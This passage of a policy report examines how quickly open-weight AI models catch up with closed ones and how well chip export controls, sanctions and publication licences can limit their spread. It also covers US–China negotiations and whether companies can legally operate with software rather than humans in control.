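| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

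Mozilla's figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up. The length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If both trends continued, open-weight models would draw level in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag in general ability show no steady narrowing, at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

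In hacking, the lag did shrink, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in July 2026, by AISI's estimates. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a later test on three simulated computer networks, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of openly available models has kept rising.

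### Why the gap may be wider in real work

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. One possible reason is that developers can train a model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark, or on the questions themselves if they have leaked, which raises its score more than its general ability. The two groups of benchmarks may also test different skills, so such training may not explain the whole difference.

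A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. If the best closed model answers 97% of the questions correctly and an open-weight model 95%, the test may be too easy to show how far apart they are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore compared models on the benchmarks that mattered in each period instead of one fixed set.

Many benchmark questions are short, but a real job can take dozens of steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, they look almost equal on one-step questions. But on a 50-step job that a single mistake would ruin, the first succeeds about 61% of the time and the second about 36%. AISI found a longer lag on long hacking tasks than on narrow ones, which fits this pattern.

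Closed developers may also learn more from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area that closed developers could dominate, possibly by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback. A developer that publishes its weights sees less of this feedback because many users run the model elsewhere.

However, plenty of work does not need the best model. Mozilla finds that open-weight and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. *My bets on open models* predicts that businesses will increasingly use open-weight models for repetitive work. The wider gap between the best closed and open-weight models makes little difference to those businesses, or to a criminal whose plan needs only a moderately capable model.

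### The falling cost of running a model

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If a task costs $1,000 to run today, then at that rate it would cost:

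- $1,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $77 after one year
- $77 ÷ 13 ≈ $6 after two years

The thirteenfold figure is a rough average, because the rate varies with the task and with how new the ability is. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, so after one year the $1,000 task might cost anything from about $53 to $143. Costs fall fastest when an ability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

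These are the costs of running models. Training costs seem to fall much more slowly. Goldstein and Salib's figure is a halving every eight months, or about a 2.8-fold fall a year. An organisation that can download the weights does not have to pay for training.

The 13-fold estimate also includes models that a government or developer can withhold. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. OpenAI made both of the models compared, and it can refuse a customer. Anyone it refused would have to wait for an open-weight model to become as good and as cheap.

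The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also becomes easier to get. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most capable models of the time. Once a capability reaches consumer hardware, users no longer need a cloud company that a regulator could supervise.

### Access and performance

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs help leading developers as well as followers. When developers learn to do more with the same compute, more organisations can afford a given capability (the "access effect"). The best-funded developers can also use the improvement to build better systems than before (the "performance effect").

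Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes 100 units of compute. A university has 10 units and a leading developer has 1,000. If methods become ten times as efficient, the university can train such a model with its 10 units. The developer can do with its 1,000 units what would previously have taken 10,000, which may produce a model with abilities that nobody has seen before. The developer still has 100 times as much compute as the university.

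The lag can therefore stay the same while the abilities available to everyone keep growing. The best-funded developers will usually discover new dangers first, so a government that watches them can get some warning. But if a university's model can help design a weapon, a better model elsewhere makes people safer only if someone uses it for defence.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She argues that governments should use this time to prepare for a world in which the capability is common. A gate can protect or lengthen the buffer, but only the preparation has lasting value.

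A hypothetical model finds serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders who have the model need six months to repair the flaws. Until then, attackers who have it cause $100 million of damage a month. An equally good open-weight model appears four months after the first one.

| Policy | Damage |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model immediately | 6 months × $100 million = $600 million |
| Only defenders get it for four months, and they start repairs at once | 2 months × $100 million = $200 million |
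| Nobody gets it for four months, and repairs start afterwards | $600 million, four months later |

The gate saves $400 million if defenders use the time, but otherwise only postpones the damage. The savings would grow with the lag until it reached six months, the time repairs take. With no lag, the gate would save nothing. The June 2026 order against Anthropic resembled the last row of the table, because the company had to cut off defenders along with everyone else.

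Two weeks after that order, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap. This seems too strong. CAISI, the US government's testing body for AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Uren's practical advice does not depend on the gap having closed, and that same week the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were urging organisations to prepare.

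Preparing a defence helps only once it reaches the people at risk. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws by working backwards from repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Software companies can reduce this risk by delivering updates sooner after they publish a repair.

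Defenders may also need more time than the lag gives them. A wave of critical software flaws in October 2026, which some called "Black October", strained emergency responders. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took that strain as a sign that the system was working, but expected the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. The mismatch could be far worse in biology. If a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute, as Amodei expects, a lag of a few months covers little of that work.

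### Who uses open-weight models?

A model can be available everywhere without being widely used. The 2026 figure of about 61% for Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter covers only the most popular models on that service. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed all of the service's traffic for a year to November 2025. They put the Chinese open-weight share at about 13% on average, rising to nearly 30% in some weeks.

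OpenRouter's data omits people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, and businesses that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud company, so it probably overstates the Chinese share. It also omits models that companies run on their own hardware, and customers who buy directly from a specialist host such as Fireworks, so it understates the popularity of open-weight models.

The service counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, rather than spending. If Chinese models processed 61% of the tokens at a fifth of other models' price, they would receive only about 24% of the spending. A high share of tokens may mean that customers use cheap models for large amounts of routine work and pay more for a closed model when the task is difficult.

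Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that in the year to August 2025 Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than American developers. But downloads don't directly measure use, because one company may download the same file many times and a single copy can serve thousands of users. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe the global adoption of Chinese open-weight models as widespread but urge policymakers to find out how people deploy them before acting.

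Some countries could replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, compares open weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies won telecoms contracts abroad. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over its own network. The comparison fits the data centres and support that go with open weights better than the weights themselves, because a country can keep using the weights without the developer's permission.

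### Distillation and the Moonshot allegations

Distillation lets a capability spread across borders even if no weights do. A developer can train its own model on the answers of another company's model, and so acquire some results of that company's research without learning how the company achieved them.

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 6.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. Moonshot's total would be too small to replace ordinary training, but carefully chosen answers could still be valuable in the later stages, when a developer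 teaches a model how to approach particular tasks.

In July a White House official made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, though Moonshot had already denied using distillation to build it. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so Moonshot would have had little more than five weeks to copy it, and the export order had taken Fable offline for about half of that time. This supports the researchers who doubted that Moonshot could have distilled on the scale alleged. But Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer. An investigator would need Anthropic's customer records and Moonshot's training data to settle the matter.

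CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that the companies behind July's open-weights letter also rejected the charge that Kimi relied on stolen material. In the letter, they described distillation as a common technique and asked policymakers to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". That is a reasonable argument against a general ban, but the signatories had no evident way of knowing how Moonshot trained K3.

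### What could slow the spread

Chips are the scarcest input. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese founders who think the chip shortage puts China roughly two years behind. But by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model is three months behind. So far, China's large disadvantage in compute has led to a much smaller one in published models, partly because followers can catch up with few resources.

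The shortage may affect how many people can use a model more than whether a Chinese developer can build it. Smuggling eases the shortage somewhat. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Developers of hosted models can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, blocking suspicious patterns of questions and hiding the model's full reasoning. A determined competitor can respond by spreading its questions over many accounts, and Anthropic says this has happened. The US government could also sanction developers that distil other companies' models, but an article in Lawfare argues that this would not change their incentives. Chinese cities compete to reward AI companies, for example with vouchers for computing time.

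Fewer open releases would probably slow the spread more. In July 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry talked with developers about a possible bar on publishing their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cited. After the ministry's draft export controls in October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that China might be moving away from its long support for open releases. By Raschka's figures, without Chinese models the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

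China also has reasons to keep allowing open releases. Cheung and Wang argue that these releases help make up for its shortage of compute and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. They expect a tiered system in which companies can publish basic models freely, the most advanced go through a security review and the most sensitive stay in China. The October draft fits this only in part, since it promises automatic licences for open releases. American companies could also fill some of the gap, as Amazon did when it published Ergo on 1 December.

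## Which controls still work after the weights have spread?

Open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones, so a government cannot rely for long on confining a capability to a few hosted models. It can still control some of what people need to run a model, and penalise what they do with it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

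A chokepoint is something that users need and only a few suppliers provide. Advanced chips are chokepoints, and so are large data centres to a lesser degree. The developer is also one until it publishes the model's weights. Published weights are not a chokepoint, because anyone with a copy can supply another. But badly designed controls can backfire. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warned that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons might be increasing the danger.

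| Control | Who must obey | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Chip sellers and resellers | Smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones | Lost sales, and more reason for China to make its own chips |
| Limits on renting chips remotely | Chip suppliers and data-centre owners abroad | Small customers and those who hide their ownership | Checks on customers |
| Orders to download sites and cloud hosts | Companies such as Hugging Face and Amazon | Private copies and foreign sites | Lawful users lose a cheap model |
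| Purchasing bans | Government agencies and contractors | Everyone else | Agencies have less choice |
| Sanctions on developers | Companies that do business with the developer | Weights that people have already downloaded | Retaliation |
| Licences to publish weights | Developers in the country | Foreign developers | Delay, and conflict with free speech |
| Liability for deployers | Businesses that use a model | Criminals, and firms with no assets | Firms may avoid useful models |
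| Defences against misuse | Software makers, laboratory suppliers and others | Dangers with no practical defence | Continual spending |

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the extended requirement still applied.

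In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include enough supply for American customers and independent testing of the chips in the United States.

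A Chinese company that could not import the chips it wanted could still rent them in a foreign data centre, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated renting a server as a service outside export law. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that regulates the chips in the data centre instead. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any country.

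The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it may need a licence then.
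- Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold is easier to understand as a number of chips. A chip's processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For Nvidia's H100, this is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800.

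12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips with similar raw speed. With 760 of them, the same run would take about five months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take about thirty times as long, or nearly 13 years. A company could therefore train a model like V3 while staying under the threshold, but not one of today's largest models. It could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but this setup would be better for answering users' questions than for training, because chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data.

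BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since a customer could use the same chips to train a language model.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which may strengthen the few companies that already dominate cloud computing.

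The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, but its own commitment is uncertain. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The government imposed the rule without first consulting the public (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), though companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge.

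### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

The best evidence that the chip export controls have had an effect is China's shortage of chips, since nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and in 2024 DeepSeek's founder said that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Chip smuggling and rentals abroad also suggest that Chinese companies could not get enough chips legally at home.

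The gap in model quality, however, is smaller than the gap in compute would imply. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a developer with a seventh of the compute would need about 2.8 halvings, or 22 months, to catch up. The lag on general benchmarks is only about three months. Distillation, published research and rented chips could all help explain the difference, as could American companies' use of many of their chips to serve customers rather than train models.

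Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already weakened control over chips. It proposes combining chip controls with limits on access to models. According to an article in Just Security, a journal of national security law, controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

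Stricter enforcement might have a larger effect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese firms in 2030:

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent American chips through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
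| Strict controls on smuggling, renting and chip sales | 17 times | 5 times |

These scenarios suggest that strict controls would achieve much less if China learned to make enough chips itself, but they do not show what the earlier controls achieved. Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that restricting sales encourages China to develop that capacity.

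Chip controls also don't stop people who already have enough hardware from downloading a model. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned in 2024 that published weights could undercut the controls, because a country can use a model without buying the chips needed to train it.

### Download sites and cloud hosts

Few people can run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware, so most users still depend on hosts. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would probably lead many hosts to decide that the revenue from a model wasn't worth the legal risk and drop it, even if most of their customers used it harmlessly.

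Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but argues that firms providing access to them are often well placed to deal with misuse. A cloud company can close an abusive customer's account without taking the model away from everyone else. It can do this only if it knows what customers are doing, and many businesses run their own models to keep their data private.

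Stopping downloads altogether is harder. NTIA observes that if other countries allow open weights, a government would have to block the foreign websites that publish them. In the United States, this would require internet filtering that could also block lawful material.

### Government purchasing and the House report

Sharma says a US ban on downloads might be unlawful, and that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. For example, the December 2025 defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

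On 20 November 2026 two Republican House committee chairs, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, proposed going further. Their *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), companies choose the models for their low cost, easy customisation and strong performance, and American developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative.

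Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names three of the companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommend supporting American open-weight models, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation. Barring Chinese models from federal contract work could also affect contractors' private customers, since a contractor may find it simpler to use one permitted model for all its work.

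The chairs compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American networks. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove that equipment and later had to add about $3 billion. Sharma notes that the work is still unfinished after six years. But a company can replace a model without removing any hardware. It may need to adapt its software and repeat its tests, which could be expensive if it has customised the model heavily. Sharma nevertheless considers this dependence shallow so far. The greater risk is that customers come to rely on a Chinese developer's next release.

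The proposals also face a change of control in Congress. Democrats won it in the election on 3 November, according to Rhodium, so both chairs will lose their posts in January 2027. An earlier, milder bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Sanctions on developers

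The Commerce Department can add a foreign company to its Entity List. American suppliers then need a licence to sell the company controlled goods, and these licences are usually hard to get. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that by 17 June 2026 the Trump administration had not added them because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

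After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the administration considered adding the company to the list too, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The department did add seven Southeast Asian entities in November, Rhodium reports. They included Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. It still published GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, seventeen months later. The listing may have made the model slower or more expensive to develop, but it did not prevent its release. The Entity List also does not stop Americans from downloading a listed company's weights, because it restricts only what they send to the company.

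Treasury sanctions can be broader, freezing a company's assets in the United States and forbidding Americans to do business with it. They could cut off Moonshot's hosting fees, since large hosts need a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3. Free downloads would be harder to restrict because the law exempts informational materials. Sanctions are therefore better at reducing a developer's income than at removing its existing models from circulation.

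### Licences to publish weights

A government could require developers to get permission before publishing the weights of very capable models. This requirement would apply before a release became irreversible, but only to developers within the government's reach. According to another article in Just Security, applying export controls to open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on AI regulation, proposes blocking a release only if rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

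In the United States, such licences may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, finding that source code could be speech and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a new decision.

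Whether model weights are speech is less clear. One essay in Lawfare argues that weights serve only as instructions for a machine, whereas programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues that weights should not receive First Amendment protection. A researcher might reply that people publish weights so that others can study them, and that scientific data can be protected even if only a computer can process it.

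Others focus on what the weights produce. Lawfare has also published the view that laws on language models regulate "pure speech" and should face strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends protection for chatbots' outputs in particular. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes an intermediate position, accepting that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional but pointing out that a chatbot can express opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds.

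A court might not have to choose between these views. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but treated the order as a restriction on what the program did. A government could defend a limit on weights in the same way if the limit depended on a model's dangerous ability, such as designing a virus, rather than the opinions it expresses.

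*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment safeguards into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The safeguards would make the system more likely to survive in court. The Supreme Court described the usual ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, a court must promptly review any refusal, and the government must prove that the restriction is justified. Officials also need clear standards.

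For model weights, this might mean a published test for dangerous abilities and a decision within 30 days. If the government refused a licence, it would have to prove the danger in court. This would be slower than the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which came in a letter with no published standard. The delay would matter less for an unreleased model.

### Liability and defences

Businesses remain legally responsible for how they use a downloaded model, so liability can discourage careless use without restricting the publication of weights. For example, a hospital might refuse a model that its insurer considered untested. Liability does little to deter someone planning a crime or a company that can't pay for the harm it causes.

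Other measures make misuse harder whether the person uses an open-weight or a hosted model. To make a dangerous virus from instructions, someone needs genetic material, equipment and other supplies. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* proposes controlling these physical steps first. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and check who the customer is. However, a buyer may be able to go to a supplier that does not check.

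Hacking has no comparable physical step, so the main defence is to fix software flaws before attackers use them. Thousands of software companies and their customers have to keep doing this, but it does not depend on finding every copy of a model.

### Do bans mainly drive users elsewhere?

*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the June order was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The Just Security article on AI leadership warns that limits on American open-weight models would shift users to Chinese ones. This is plausible because the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so most users abroad would lose little by switching.

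A US ban on Chinese models would probably constrain American businesses more than individuals. Airbnb could not easily keep using a banned model in secret, because its engineers, auditors or business partners might find out. It would have to switch to a weaker American open-weight model or pay more for a hosted one. American regulators could reach either supplier more easily than a Chinese developer. Individuals with their own hardware, and people abroad, could keep using Chinese models.

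The clearest evidence of displacement comes from chips, where it made the controls less effective but did not cancel them. Chinese companies used smuggling and foreign rentals to recover some of the compute they had lost access to. They did not recover all of it, or the United States would not still have such a large lead.

The evidence about malicious users is older. In 2024, OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its hosted models. The hackers chose a service that could monitor them even though open-weight models were available. Hosted models were further ahead of open-weight ones then, so attackers may now be less willing to accept monitoring to get a better model.

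### What would the United States and China have to agree?

A single state can stop its own developers from publishing weights and can make it inconvenient for local businesses to use a model. It cannot make a foreign developer keep its weights private, inspect data centres abroad without permission, or recall copies already downloaded. The United States and China could do more together, because most leading developers are in one of the two countries.

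The United States and China settled little in their 2026 talks. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain under human control.

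A useful agreement on open weights would first have to define which models are too dangerous to publish. Since compute thresholds become outdated, the United States and China would need to accept the same tests of what models can do. Each would also have to require developers to submit models for testing before release, and tell the other if it found a serious danger. Otherwise, a model could fail a test in the United States while an equally dangerous one was published in China.

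The agreement would also have to cover weight theft, distillation and data centres in other countries. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but they would find it harder to establish what the chips were computing. They would have almost no chance of finding a copy of the weights on a portable drive. An agreement could therefore control future releases much better than models that are already public.

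Both governments have reasons to negotiate. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi called in July for open-source cooperation but also for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that China has not decided how to balance the two. China's draft export rules would give it advance notice of important releases, which it would need to carry out an agreement.

Chips would be the hardest part of the bargain. Open releases help Chinese developers compete despite their shortage of compute, so China would probably want better access to chips in return for restricting those releases. American supporters of strict chip controls want to limit that access. According to Rhodium, they believe the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too, and they see chip controls as the way to slow China down.

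## Can a company legally operate with no human in charge?

Companies can already leave many of their decisions to AI. Whether they could do without human beings altogether depends on three legal questions:

- May AI make a company's decisions?
- May a company exist without human owners?
- May an AI itself be a legal person?

Human owners might leave every decision to an AI agent, but the company, not the agent, would still be the legal person. In 2026 Argentina's government and a Delaware state commission each proposed a new type of company for AI to run. Several other American states have passed or considered laws against AI personhood.

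### Human directors and software managers

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies. Its corporation law requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Directors may still take advice from software and let it handle routine business.

This rule does not apply to limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's owners, called members, write most of its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. The agreement can give legal effect to a program's output. Some businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that only software calculates.

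Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, suggests that the law could eventually make a self-aware AI a legal person, so that it could serve as a director or manager. Company law may not require self-awareness, though, because software can act through a company without it.

### Bayern's company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that some American statutes already let software control an LLC that has no members. A human founder would adopt an operating agreement that binds the company to follow the software's decisions, then give up membership. If the company survived the founder's departure, the software could buy property and make contracts in the company's name, and nobody inside the company could overrule it.

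The argument therefore depends on whether the company survives without a member. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. Such periods give someone time to arrange a successor when a sole owner dies, but Bayern argues that nothing in the statutes limits LLCs to conventional uses.

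A court might still insist that every LLC have a member. Bayern's alternative is for two LLCs to own each other. The argument is that an LLC may be a member of another LLC, and the statutes do not say that a chain of ownership must end with a human. Corporation law restricts a similar arrangement. A company controlled by a corporation cannot vote any shares it holds in that corporation, since the corporation's directors could otherwise use the votes to keep themselves in power. LLC statutes usually have no equivalent rule.

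Human members could also remain in name only. An agreement might require 990 of 1,000 scattered members to approve any change, which would make it almost impossible for them to interfere with the software.

### Objections to Bayern's argument

Bayern's essay mainly answers the lawyer Matt Scherer, who, by Bayern's account, argues that a company without members stops being an LLC because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the statute's working rules, which describe how a company can continue after its last member leaves. Virginia even lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. However, these "shelf" companies normally sit unused until an owner takes over. Bayern accepts that they differ from a company run by software, so they are weak evidence that legislators meant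 to allow one.

Scherer also expects courts to reject the result as absurd. Bayern asks what a court would do about it. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours learn eight months later who controls the company, when the house is worth $390,000. The seller has been paid in full, the neighbours have no obvious legal claim, and dissolving the company would not remedy any injury. Bayern adds that American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive state would be enough to make such companies possible.

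The house example is persuasive partly because nobody has suffered a loss. If the software had defrauded the seller, a court would have good reason to intervene. Bayern agrees that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve the company, but he is confident that courts rarely dissolve a working business. Pileggi, Brennecke and Abner (2026), in *Semi-Annual Review of Key Delaware Corporate & Commercial Decisions*, describe a ruling on dissolution by Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes. The court held that dissolving an LLC ultimately depends on the authority of the state that chartered it, and not purely on contract.

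Bayern's argument is more convincing as a reading of the statutes than as a prediction of how a serious dispute would end. He describes what the law permits and leaves open whether legislators should change it. He quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who thinks humanity's survival may depend on rejecting companies with no human in charge.

### Argentina's bill

In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the general company law, which dates from 1972. It would create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could run and which would not need human shareholders. Legal analyses cited in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) found that even the most autonomous version, which keeps its records on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), would need:

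- a human representative to sign anything that requires a person's signature
- a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation
- a human compliance officer wherever rules against money laundering apply.

A director who configured or supervised the AI would also remain answerable for what it did. The promoter's liability may cover only obligations that arise when the company is formed. If so, a customer whom the company harms three years later might have no claim against the promoter.

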